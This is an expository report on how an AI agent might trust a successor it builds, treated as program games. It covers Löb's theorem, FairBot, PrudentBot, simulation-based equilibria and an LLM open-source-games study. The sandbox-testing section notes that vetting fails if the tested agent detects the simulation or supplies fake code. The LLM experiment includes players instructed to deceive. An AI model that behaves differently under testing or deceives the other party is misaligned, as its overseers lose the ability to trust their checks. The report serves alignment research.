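# Trust between an AI agent and the successor it creates, treated as a game between programs that can read each other

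## The decision to hand work to an agent one has built

An artificial agent that can write software can write another agent or rewrite itself. Either way, it has to decide whether to hand its work to the resulting agent. Researchers in the theory of rational agents study this decision mostly with logic, game theory and decision theory. One approach treats it as a move in a game between two programs that can read each other's code. In this report, the *creator* is the agent that designs, accepts or switches on another agent, and the *successor* is the agent that carries on the creator's work.

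*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of what changes when an agent is part of the world it acts on, calls the general problem robust delegation. In one sense the creator has all the power, because it decides which successor will exist, but in another the successor does, because it is more capable. The paper's examples include a human building an AI system, an AI system relying on its future selves, and an AI system building something smarter than itself. The problem also arises without AI, as when a king leaves his throne to an heir or a founder wants an organisation to keep its purpose.

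### A worked decision

Suppose that keeping control is worth 1 to the creator. Handing over to a faithful successor is worth 3, because the successor does the work better. Handing over to an unfaithful one costs 10. If p is the probability that the successor is faithful, the handover has an expected value of

3p − 10(1 − p) = 13p − 10,

and this exceeds 1 only when p is greater than 11/13, about 85 percent. At 80 percent the handover still has a positive expected value, 0.4, and the creator should nevertheless keep the work.

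The threshold depends on the stakes. It is (k − b)/(g − b), where k is the value of keeping control, g the value of a good handover and b the value of a bad one. If a bad handover is worth −100 instead of −10, the creator needs a 98 percent chance that the handover will go well. If the creator can undo the damage, so that a bad handover is worth 0, a one-in-three chance is enough.

Successors may also build successors. If each generation is faithful with probability 99 percent, independently of the others, and one unfaithful agent compromises every generation after it, the chance that the whole chain is faithful drops below 11/13 at the seventeenth generation. This is one reason researchers want something firmer than an estimate and look for *tiling* properties. A property tiles if each agent that has it chooses only successors that also have it, through any number of generations.

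Creator and successor may be the same agent at two times. Demski (2024), in *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for research partners, describes this as the usual way to picture the problem. An agent about to change its own code is choosing which agent will run tomorrow, and its current version will not be around to correct the new one. Demski and Garrabrant see no deep difference between building a successor that shares one's goals and keeping one's own goals stable, because to an agent inside the world, its future self is one more part of the environment. A self-modifying agent can make small edits and check only what changed, which probably raises p for each edit. But a long run of small edits is a long chain of generations, so the arithmetic above still applies.

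### Why the creator cannot just predict

A creator could raise p by working out beforehand what the successor will do, but Fallenstein and Soares (2015) argue in *Vingean Reflection* that this fails where the successor would be most useful. A creator that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail, they reason, would already be as smart as the successor, and so would hardly need it. They call this limit on prediction the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

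People approve designs without being able to predict exactly what they will do. Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers did not know which moves it would make, but they knew how it searched the tree of possible continuations and concluded from this, with good reason, that it was trying to win and was competent at it. In Demski and Garrabrant's more everyday example, a driver plans the route to a new city and leaves the individual steps to a later self.

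The principle has exceptions. A successor can be useful because it is faster, runs somewhere else, or is one of a thousand copies, and then the creator may well be able to foresee what it does. Some answers are also hard to find but easy to check. For example, a creator that could not factor a large number can quickly multiply the proposed factors. But a creator that checks every action before it takes effect has kept control, and it can do this only where there is a quick test for good actions. A long plan in an unfamiliar situation usually has no such test.

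The creator can then reason about the successor only in general terms, trying to establish that *all* of the successor's actions will have some property without finding out which actions those are. Standard expected utility theory is poorly suited to this. As Demski and Garrabrant explain, it assumes an agent that knows all the logical consequences of what it knows, and if such an agent knows that its successor will act rationally, it also knows what the successor will do. The 85 percent threshold still holds, but the theory doesn't explain how a creator with limited computing power could arrive at p.

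Fallenstein and Soares therefore turn to agents that use formal proofs, since one proof can cover all of a successor's actions at once. They grant that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but argue that no other available formal model of abstract reasoning was as good.

### What there is to trust

So far, "faithful" has meant three separate things. The successor has to reason correctly, it has to pursue the goal its creator intended, and its reasoning and goal have to determine what it does.

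Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, uses a delivery drone to separate goals from beliefs. The same drone can carry a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. Even with the right goal, it is unsafe if its map marks a highway as the delivery address, because it will set the pizza down in traffic. The example extends to action. A drone with the right goal and a correct map can still leave the pizza on a highway if its battery routine makes it land wherever it is when the charge runs low.

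Evidence about a successor's reasoning, goal or action is weak evidence about the other two. Evidence of excellent reasoning can even be a reason for more caution, since it makes a successor with the wrong goal more dangerous. A creator that is 95 percent sure of correct reasoning, 95 percent sure of the goal given correct reasoning, and 95 percent sure of the action given both is only 85.7 percent sure of a faithful successor, which is barely above the threshold in the worked decision. At 94 percent each, its overall confidence falls below the threshold.

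A creator can use logic to learn a good deal about whether a method of reasoning leads to truth, and a proof about a program's code can establish that the program acts only on certain conclusions. But the successor's goal also needs a *specification*, a precise statement of what the successor must do or bring about, and logic does not supply one. Demski and Garrabrant identify two basic difficulties of delegation. An agent that cannot write out exactly what it wants will find it hard to guarantee that its successor will help, and delegation is pointless unless the successor can learn and do things that the creator cannot.

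### The Prisoner's Dilemma, played by programs

The Prisoner's Dilemma is game theory's standard model of two agents that would both gain from trust but have reason to withhold it. Each player chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). In each cell below, the first number is the row player's payoff.

| | Other player: C | Other player: D |
|---|---|---|
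| **C** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **D** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting raises a player's payoff by 1 whatever the other player does, from 2 to 3 if the other cooperates and from −1 to 0 if the other defects. It also lowers the other player's payoff by 3. Two players who both follow this reasoning get 0 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. Critch (2016) uses slightly different numbers in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, and stresses that the payoffs must already include everything the players care about. If a defector would lose its reputation, that loss belongs in the payoff table, and the game may no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

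If the players are programs, each can take the other's source code as input, and that code determines what the other will do with any input. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, set up this game in a few lines of Python. Each player is a function that receives the opponent's source code and returns C or D, and the outcome is found by running each player on the other's code. The simplest players ignore their input. CooperateBot always returns C and DefectBot always returns D, so a match between them gives CooperateBot −1 and DefectBot 3.

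*Open-source game theory* is the study of games between programs that can read each other. The argument for defection relies on the other player's move staying the same whatever one does. In these games, that move can depend on the text of one's own program, so the argument no longer settles whether to defect.

### Proof, provability and truth

To use an opponent's code, a program must be able to draw conclusions from it, and formal proof is the most reliable way to do so. A formal proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. A program can check a proof because doing so takes no insight. Critch and colleagues give their players a proof checker, which takes the opponent's code, a candidate proof and a claim about the opponent, and returns "true" only if the proof is valid. A player searches for a proof by trying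 every string of characters up to a length limit, in alphabetical order.

Whether the search finds a proof depends on the length limit. Anyone can see from DefectBot's code that it defects against everyone, but no proof of this fits into ten characters, so a search with that limit finds nothing. With a limit of a billion characters, or some 200,000 pages, the search finds a proof.

These proofs usually use *Peano arithmetic* (PA), the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. One can encode programs, their runs, and proofs as numbers, so PA can express facts about any program in any language and about its own proofs. For a sentence φ, the formula □φ means that some number encodes a PA proof of φ.

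Three claims are easy to confuse. The first is φ itself, for example, that a certain program returns C. The second is "PA ⊢ φ", the claim, made from outside the theory, that a PA proof of φ exists. The third is □φ, which, as Levine emphasises, is a sentence of arithmetic that can be used inside PA's own proofs.

A proof system is *sound* if everything it proves is true, and mathematicians have no serious doubt that PA is sound. But PA does not prove every true statement of arithmetic. In 1931 Kurt Gödel constructed a sentence G that PA proves equivalent to "G is not provable in PA". If PA proved G, it would also prove that G is provable in PA, and would contradict itself. So if PA is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, it does not prove G, and G is therefore true.

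An agent that acts because it has proved "my opponent will cooperate" can trust that proof only if its proof system is sound. Ideally, the agent could prove that its own system is sound, at least in the form □φ → φ (if φ is provable, then φ), which logicians call a reflection principle. For which sentences φ can PA prove this principle?

### Löb's theorem

The answer came out of a question that Leon Henkin posed in 1952. Gödel's sentence asserts its own unprovability, and Henkin wanted to know about a sentence that asserts its own *provability*. Martin Löb replied three years later with something more general, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts. PA proves □φ → φ only in the trivial case where it already proves φ:

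If PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

PA can prove a version of this about itself, which logicians write □(□φ → φ) → □φ.

Suppose φ is "1 + 1 = 3". By Löb's theorem, if PA could prove the conditional "if PA proves that 1 + 1 = 3, then 1 + 1 = 3", it would also prove that 1 + 1 = 3. This holds even though the conditional seems harmless, given that PA proves only truths.

The proof needs three facts about provability. First, if PA proves A, it also proves □A. Second, from □(A → B) and □A, PA can derive □B. Third, PA proves □A → □□A, which is the first fact stated within PA. Suppose that PA proves □φ → φ. Gödel's technique for constructing sentences that refer to themselves gives a sentence θ that PA proves equivalent to □θ → φ. In words, θ states "if I am provable, then φ". The next steps can be carried out within PA.

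1. Suppose θ is provable. Then □θ → φ is provable too, because PA proves the two equivalent.
2. If θ is provable, then □θ is also provable. Combining this with step 1, φ is provable. So □θ → □φ.
3. By assumption □φ → φ. Hence □θ → φ.
4. But that is just what θ states, so PA has proved θ.
5. Since PA has proved θ, it also proves □θ, and with step 3 it proves φ.

The Open Logic Project's textbook chapter *Löb's Theorem* explains the reasoning behind the theorem with a mock proof that Santa Claus exists. Let X be the sentence "if X is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose X is true. Then, by what X states, Santa Claus exists. This shows that if X is true, Santa Claus exists, which is X itself. So X is true, and Santa Claus exists. The argument is a paradox, but replacing truth with provability turns it into a theorem, and the argument then works only for those φ where PA proves □φ → φ.

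Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which φ is a contradiction, written ⊥. The formula □⊥ → ⊥ means that PA is consistent, that is, that it does not prove a contradiction. So if PA proves its own consistency, it proves a contradiction.

A theory can be consistent but unsound, meaning that it contains no contradiction but proves something false. One example is Peano arithmetic (PA) with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent. The axiom is false, but PA cannot refute it, so adding it creates no contradiction. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) consider a program that searches for proofs in this theory. A creator that checked its successor's reasoning only for contradictions would approve such a program.

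LaVictoire (2015), in *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research*, explains that the theorem recurs in work on self-modifying agents because it shows the basic kind of self-reference that appears when a program treats its own output as part of the world. Because of the theorem, a creator that reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA) cannot in general infer that an action is safe from the fact that its successor has proved the action safe in PA. Researchers call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. The theorem can also help a program find grounds to cooperate, because to prove φ it is enough to prove that φ is true if it is provable.

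Slepnev (2017), in *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, proposed that accepting a successor and cooperating with another program are the same problem, because in both cases an agent must make sure that a second agent, too complex for it to understand fully, will serve the first agent's goals. If so, an agent could use the same code to judge a proposed successor and to decide whether to cooperate, and a good theory of one problem would also apply to the other.

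## Programs that read each other: matching text and running simulations

The simplest thing a program can do with another program's code is compare it with its own, and the next simplest is to run it. Either method can produce cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, without the program having to prove anything.

### The program game

The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs is one example of a program game. The underlying game, called the base game, can be any ordinary game, and with more than two players each program receives the source code of all the others. If two players submit p₁ and p₂, the moves are p₁(p₂) and p₂(p₁), and player 1 receives

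u₁(p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁)),

where u₁ is player 1's payoff in the base game. Programs may use random numbers, in which case the payoff is an average.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) defines a program equilibrium as a set of programs, one per player, such that no player can gain by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs. This is the Nash equilibrium, game theory's standard notion of a stable outcome, applied to the choice of programs. Every program must also produce a move, which Tennenholtz guarantees by using a programming language without loops and heavily penalizing faulty programs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) mentions another solution, which is to count a program that never stops as having defected.

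Access to source code adds new equilibria, but two DefectBots are still in equilibrium because defecting is the best response to a program that ignores its input.

Preston McAfee described this setting in 1984, J. V. Howard in 1988 and Ariel Rubinstein in 1998, all before it had its current name. All three found the same cooperative program that Tennenholtz later used. In *Program equilibrium* (2011), van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge credit Howard with the concept and Tennenholtz with formalising it further.

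### Matching text

That program is now usually called CliqueBot. It compares the opponent's source code with its own, cooperates if the two texts are identical, and otherwise defects.

Two CliqueBots cooperate and get 2 each. If one player switches to any other program, the texts no longer match and the remaining CliqueBot defects. The player who switched then gets at most 0, by defecting too. Neither player gains from switching, so mutual cooperation is a program equilibrium.

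Tennenholtz extends the idea to any game with finitely many players and moves. The players agree on a target, which may involve randomised moves, and all submit the same text. The text contains each player's part in the target and a punishment for each player. If all the programs match, each plays its part. If player i's program differs, the others play the moves that minimise player i's payoff when player i responds as well as possible. This payoff is called player i's minimax value. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 0, the payoff from mutual defection, because the best response to defection is to defect.

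Tennenholtz's folk theorem states that the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly those that the players can reach by choosing their moves independently and that give every player at least its minimax value. Mutual cooperation is therefore one stable outcome among many. Suppose one player always cooperates and the other cooperates 60 percent of the time. In the payoff table used here, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, so the first player gets 3 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.8 and the second gets 3 − 0.6 = 2.4. Both payoffs are above the minimax value of 0, so a program equilibrium can sustain this outcome. It cannot sustain one where the first player always cooperates and the second always defects, because the first would get −1 and could get at least 0 with DefectBot. The theorem doesn't determine which of the stable outcomes the players will reach.

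In practice, CliqueBot's weakness is that it needs an exact match. Two CliqueBots defect against each other if one has an added comment or a renamed variable, even though neither change affects how the program behaves. In the podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld told Filan that a single extra space is enough. So is writing "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" in place of "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect". Players who can talk beforehand can agree on a text, but programmers working separately are unlikely to write the same one.

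Tests looser than exact matching also have problems. Nakayama generalises Howard's program to one that recognises a family of similar programs as well as exact copies, but the programmer must still define the family. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many entries searched for particular words in the opponent's code, and the winner contained those words but defected anyway.

An agent that relies on text matching can approve only a successor that is an exact copy of itself. That helps somewhat if the agent wants many copies, but CliqueBot's test rejects any change to the code, whether it is an improvement or a fault.

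### Running the other program

A test based on behaviour would ignore comments and variable names. The obvious one is to run the opponent's program with one's own code as input and copy the move it returns. A program that does this cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot.

The simulating program, however, never produces a move against a copy of itself. The first program starts by running the second, which starts by running the first, and so on without end, so no simulation ever returns an answer. This happens only when both sides simulate. If one player commits to this program and the other then chooses a reply, the best reply is a program that cooperates.

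Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, gives the chain a bottom by adding a small chance of cooperating without looking:

1. With probability ε, cooperate.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program on this program's code and return the move it returns.

Oesterheld calls this program the ε-grounded FairBot, after FairBot, a program that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates. When two ε-grounded FairBots meet, each call has a chance ε of being the last, so the chain of calls ends with probability 1. The last program called cooperates, the program that called it copies that move, and so on back up the chain. Both players therefore cooperate every time, however small ε is. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round of a repeated game and then copies the opponent's previous move. The ε-grounded FairBot copies the opponent's move in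 a simulation instead of a previous round.

To see whether anyone could gain by defecting, suppose player 2 submits the ε-grounded FairBot and player 1 submits a program that defects against it with probability q. Player 2's program copies a defection only if it simulates, which has probability 1 − ε, and if the simulated program then defects, which has probability q. So it defects with probability (1 − ε)q. Player 1 saves 1 whenever it defects and loses 3 whenever player 2 does, which makes its average payoff

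2 + q − 3(1 − ε)q = 2 − (2 − 3ε)q.

If ε is below 2/3, defecting more often lowers this payoff. At exactly 2/3 defection makes no difference, and above 2/3 it raises the payoff. Two such programs are therefore in equilibrium as long as neither ε exceeds 2/3 and at least one is above zero, which is the condition Oesterheld gives. Player 1 cannot get around this by cooperating only when simulated, because its program receives the same input in the simulation as in the real game.

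The choice of ε also affects the running time. The chance that a chain consists of exactly n program runs is (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹ε, which gives an average of 1/ε. At ε = 0.05 the average is 20 runs, that is, the original program and 19 simulations nested inside one another. About one chain in twenty is longer than 58. A larger ε shortens the chain but gives more away to programs that always defect:

| ε | Average program runs against a copy | Own payoff against DefectBot | DefectBot's payoff |
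|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 1.5 | −0.67 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.05 | 20 | −0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.01 | 100 | −0.01 | 0.03 |

The program is thus never quite *unexploitable*, a term for programs that never cooperate with an opponent that defects against them. The loss can be made as small as one likes, but a smaller loss takes more computing time. Filan objected that most of this time is spent on the programs calling each other. Oesterheld agreed, but suggested that a compiler could recognise the pattern and draw the length of the chain of calls at random instead of running it.

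A second complaint is that the ε-grounded FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, and so gets 2 where it could safely have had 3. Oesterheld is less sure that this is a mistake. An opponent might choose at random between CooperateBot, a program that cooperates only with those that cooperate with CooperateBot, a third program that checks behaviour towards the second, and so on. A program that exploits CooperateBot then risks punishment from the next program in the series. This risk matters when a strategist wrote the opponent, but it is a poor reason to cooperate with an object that no strategist designed and that always cooperates, so a program has to form some view about which of the two it is facing.

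### What simulation can sustain

With three players, each program has two others to simulate, so each call produces 2(1 − ε) further calls on average. If ε is below one half, that is more than one, and the simulations can multiply without end. A program could instead simulate one opponent chosen at random, but *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that this fails in some games. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees it defect, player 1 cannot tell whether player 2 defected unprovoked or was punishing player 3 for a defection in a deeper simulation, so it doesn't know whom to punish.

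Their own program avoids both problems by controlling the random numbers that the simulated programs receive. It works in three steps.

1. It reads down a list of random numbers until it finds one below ε. The count of numbers before that one, T, is the number of imaginary earlier rounds.
2. If T is 0, it moves at once. Otherwise it runs all the programs, itself included, on the same list with some of the first entries removed. To a simulated program, the shortened list looks like an earlier round.
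3. It collects the moves into a history and responds to that history as a player in a repeated game would.

A program can now look back over many rounds and identify the first defector. If the programs run every simulation from scratch, the number of simulations still grows so fast that for small ε the average running time is infinite, even though the programs stop with probability 1. But most of the simulations are duplicates. If the programs store and reuse results, the average running time is finite and grows only as a polynomial in 1/ε.

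The outcomes these programs can sustain depend on where their random numbers come from. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for the case where all players draw on one shared list. It shows that any combination of average payoffs the players can reach, even by coordinating their random choices, can occur in equilibrium, provided that each player gets strictly more than its minimax value.

If each program has only its own private random numbers, the full folk theorem fails. The counterexample is a game in which three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If pirate 1 alone defects, it gets 14 and the others get nothing. The others can stop this by hiring lawyers, but enforcing a fair split takes two lawyers, which leaves everyone with 9. Since the others can hold a pirate to 9, text-matching programs can sustain 10 each.

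Simulating programs with private randomness cannot. Pirate 1 can submit a program that defects with probability 3/4 and bases the choice on a random number further down the list than the simulations ever cut. Within any one pirate's simulations, pirate 1 then defects in every round or in none. Pirates 2 and 3 each see a defection three times in four, but they see it independently of each other and of what pirate 1 really does. Both hire lawyers only 9/16 of the time. In the other 7/16 pirate 1 averages 13, because it gets 14 when it really defects and 10 when it doesn't. Its overall average is

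9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × 13 = 10.75,

which beats 10. The other pirates' alternative punishment, defecting themselves, still leaves pirate 1 with about 10.66. Cooper and colleagues go on to prove that no program of a broad simulation-based kind recovers the whole folk theorem without shared randomness. Exactly which outcomes such programs can reach is an open question.

The failure does not affect the Prisoner's Dilemma used here. Each player's payoff is the sum of two separate effects, −1 if it cooperates and +3 if the other player does, and for games of this kind a folk theorem also holds with private randomness. Private randomness cannot produce coordinated punishment, as in the example of the two lawyers.

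Simulation has a large practical advantage over proof because running a large neural network is easy, while proving anything about its output may be impossible.

### When only one side can simulate, and must pay

Testing a proposed successor before switching it on differs from two programs reading each other, because the creator can run the successor, the successor usually cannot run the creator, and the test uses resources. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some payoff to learn what the other will do.

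In the main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is thinking of letting an AI system from a company called Bobble manage it. If she trusts the system and it cooperates, she and Bobble gain $25,000 each. If she trusts it and it defects, she loses all her savings and Bobble makes $150,000. If she walks out, nobody gains. Bobble would make more from defecting if Alice trusted its system, so she walks out.

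Now suppose that Alice can pay $7,000 to run the system in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and see which it will do. If she always saved the fee by trusting Bobble blindly, Bobble would defect. If she always paid, Bobble would always cooperate and the fee would be wasted. Both therefore randomise in the equilibrium with trust.

Let d be the chance that Bobble's system defects. In thousands of dollars, Alice gets 25(1 − d) − 7 if she simulates and 25(1 − d) − 100d if she trusts blindly. These are equal when d is 7 percent. Bobble gets 25 by cooperating. If it defects, it gets 150 when Alice trusts it blindly and nothing when she simulates, so it is indifferent if she trusts blindly one time in six and simulates the other five. On average Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble $25,000, whereas both got nothing without simulation.

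If simulation gets cheaper, Bobble defects less often, because his rate of defection is the price divided by $100,000. Alice still simulates five times in six, since her rate depends only on Bobble's payoffs, which the price doesn't change. If simulation costs more than $20,000, the trusting equilibrium disappears. Another equilibrium, in which Bobble usually defects and Alice walks out without checking, exists at any positive price.

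Kovařík and colleagues prove that when the only obstacle is a lack of trust in the simulated player, simulation that uses few enough resources makes possible an outcome that is better for both players. In other games, simulation can do harm. Suppose two people could form a successful startup, with one of them keeping the profits in a password-protected account. If the other could simulate the choice of password with few resources, he would steal the money. The first person foresees this and never joins the startup, so both are worse off than if simulation were impossible.

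A creator's decision is simpler than Alice's if nobody is choosing the successor's behaviour strategically. In the previous section's example, a creator that is 80 percent sure its successor is faithful should keep control, which is worth 1. If it could first run a test that showed for certain whether the successor is faithful, it would hand over control to a faithful successor, which is worth 3, and otherwise keep control, for an average of 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6. That is 1.6 more than it gets without the test, so the test is worth up to 1.6 to the creator.

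Simulation gives a creator less certainty than it gives Alice. Her simulation returns one of two labelled moves, and she knows which is good for her. A creator can run a successor that is smarter than itself, just as a weak chess player can run a strong chess program, but it then sees a plan or a stretch of behaviour and still has to judge whether that serves its goal. Kovařík and colleagues also note that the other party may supply fake source code or change the code after sharing it. The method also fails if the simulated agent can tell the simulation from reality, which they expect to become harder to prevent as AI agents grow more capable.

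### Language models as players

Until recently, nearly all work on program games proved theorems about a few short programs written by hand. Large language models, which are AI systems trained on text, can also read and write code, so researchers can now study programs that nobody chose for their mathematical properties. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether these models can understand a strategy from its code, then examined the programs they write when they play.

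The first test uses 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, taken from a public library. A model reads a strategy's code and predicts whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers checked each prediction by running the strategy. To make sure the models weren't relying on names such as "TitForTat", they also tested versions of the code with comments removed and class names replaced. In the hardest version, they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. The table gives the share of correct predictions for some of the models.

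| Model | Original code | Class names hidden | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering directly | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The small drop in the last column is good evidence that the better models follow the logic of the code. CliqueBot lacks this ability, so renaming a variable defeats it. The models come from 2024 and 2025, and current ones probably do better. But the question was easier than the one a player in a program game faces. The opponent in the test always cooperates, so the models never have to predict a program whose move depends on their own code.

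In the second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages, and in each stage both players submitted a program that played ten rounds. From the second stage on, they could read the opponent's previous program before writing their next one. The researchers told some players only to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and some to use deception where it helped. They ran each pairing ten times in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and in the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, players move around a grid and gain a point for any coin they collect, but the opponent loses two points if the coin is the opponent's colour.

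All three kinds of player generally scored best against the cooperative players, who lost moderately to the other two kinds. The players told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average scores to simulate a population in which the kinds that score above average become more common. In the Coin Game, the pure score-maximisers took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperators was stable, and so was a population of deceivers.

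They describe these end points as approximate program equilibria, but their standard is weaker than Tennenholtz's definition because the calculation only compares three sets of instructions and does not search for a program that would do better. It is also unclear how much of the cooperation came from reading code. The programs inspected their opponent's source most in the first stage and much less afterwards, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler, settling on variants of tit for tat that respond to past moves. Tit for tat can sustain cooperation in a repeated game without access to source code. A cleaner test would have the models submit one program each for a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma.

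## Cooperation by proof

A program can also search for a proof of what its opponent will do. Unlike CliqueBot, such a program does not depend on how the opponent's code is written, and unlike the ε-grounded FairBot, it never has to cooperate blindly. The simplest example, *FairBot*, reads the opponent's source code and cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. Otherwise it defects.

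In this form FairBot is an idealisation, because no program can decide in general whether a statement has a proof when the proof can be any length. Barasz and colleagues therefore treat their players as formulas of arithmetic. A real program has to stop searching at some fixed proof length, which makes the mathematics harder.

### Two FairBots

When FairBot meets a copy of itself, each program cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates. The other's cooperation depends in turn on a proof that the first cooperates, and so on without end. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what the two programs would do if they searched only for proofs up to a set length. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, about 95 percent predicted that the searches would fail and both programs would defect.

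In fact both cooperate. Slepnev first proved this in an unpublished draft. In the proof that Barasz and colleagues give, the two FairBots may be different implementations. Let A be the sentence "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B the sentence "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". PA proves each of these lines:

1. □A → B. If PA proves that FairBot 1 cooperates, FairBot 2 cooperates. This follows from FairBot 2's code.
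2. □B → A. This follows from FairBot 1's code in the same way.
3. (□A and □B) → (A and B). This combines lines 1 and 2.
4. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). A proof of "A and B" contains all one needs to prove each part.
5. □(A and B) → (A and B). This follows from lines 3 and 4.
6. A and B. This follows from line 5 by Löb's theorem.

Since PA proves A and proves B, each FairBot has the proof it needs, and both cooperate.

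The regress argument assumes that a proof of cooperation would have to contain a proof about a proof about a proof, and so on without end. The proof of Löb's theorem avoids this by using a single sentence that refers to itself, in this case "if this sentence is provable, both FairBots cooperate". A few lines of reasoning about that sentence are enough to prove that both cooperate.

A proof of cooperation causes a FairBot to cooperate, but a proof of defection has no effect on it. Only cooperation can therefore be self-fulfilling, even though mutual defection might seem just as consistent, since FairBots that found no proof would defect.

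The argument depends only on what the programs do, so the FairBots can be written in different programming languages. They can even use different proof systems, as long as both systems can prove everything the argument needs.

### Why FairBot is unexploitable

If FairBot cooperates, PA has proved that the opponent cooperates. If PA is sound, the opponent really does cooperate, so FairBot never receives −1.

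A FairBot can be exploited even if its proof system is consistent. Suppose it searches for proofs in PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent, a theory that is consistent but unsound. Its opponent cooperates if PA proves a contradiction and defects otherwise. This opponent always defects, but the unsound theory proves that it cooperates, so the FairBot cooperates and gets −1.

Critch considers an objection from causal decision theory, which judges an action by its effects. Two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their moves at the same moment. Once one has proved that the other will cooperate, printing D instead of C could not affect the other's move and would apparently raise its own payoff from 2 to 3. Critch replies that no program can get this outcome, because a program that defected at that point would have different code, and the FairBot in the other room would find no proof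 that this code cooperates.

Like the ε-grounded FairBot, FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, because PA easily proves that CooperateBot cooperates. FairBot therefore gets 2 instead of the 3 it would get by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a serious fault and illustrate it with a person who has a cold. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, but predictably does not, so the host is formally in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a CooperateBot. Nobody thinks the host should "cooperate" by going out and infecting friends to repay the virus.

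### PrudentBot

Their improved program, *PrudentBot*, cooperates only if two conditions hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. CooperateBot fails the DefectBot check because it cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot and gets a payoff of 3.

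The DefectBot check needs the stronger theory because of opponents such as FairBot. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Showing that no such proof exists depends on PA being consistent, since an inconsistent theory proves everything. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency, but PA+1 has it as an axiom. Since PA proves that DefectBot defects, PA+1 can prove that PA does not also prove that DefectBot cooperates, and therefore that FairBot defects against it.

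PA+1 also proves, in the same way, that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. PA can verify that these PA+1 proofs exist, because checking a proof does not require accepting its axioms. PrudentBot's remaining condition is then the same as FairBot's, so the six-line argument applies again. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with FairBot and with itself. If it used PA for both checks, it would defect against both.

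| Payoff to | against CooperateBot | against DefectBot | against FairBot | against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

A program of this kind cannot do as well if it checks only how its opponent acts toward it. Barasz and colleagues prove that a program limited to this check that provably cooperates with FairBot will also cooperate with CooperateBot. Both opponents provably cooperate with it, so it can distinguish them only by checking how they act toward another program.

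No program does best against every opponent, because an opponent can be written to reward or punish any feature of a program. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that PA proves to cooperate with DefectBot, so PrudentBot gets 0 against it, while CooperateBot gets 2.

### Do different cooperating programs cooperate with each other?

Programmers working separately might choose different methods. Oesterheld compared FairBot, the ε-grounded FairBot, PrudentBot and CIMCIC, a program from Critch and colleagues. CIMCIC stands for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent", and the program cooperates if it can prove that implication.

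All four programs cooperate with each other, and each pair is in equilibrium. For example, when FairBot plays the ε-grounded FairBot, FairBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates. The ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates at once or simulates FairBot and copies its move, so in that case it cooperates too. The ε-grounded FairBot therefore cooperates if PA proves that it does, and by Löb's theorem PA does prove it.

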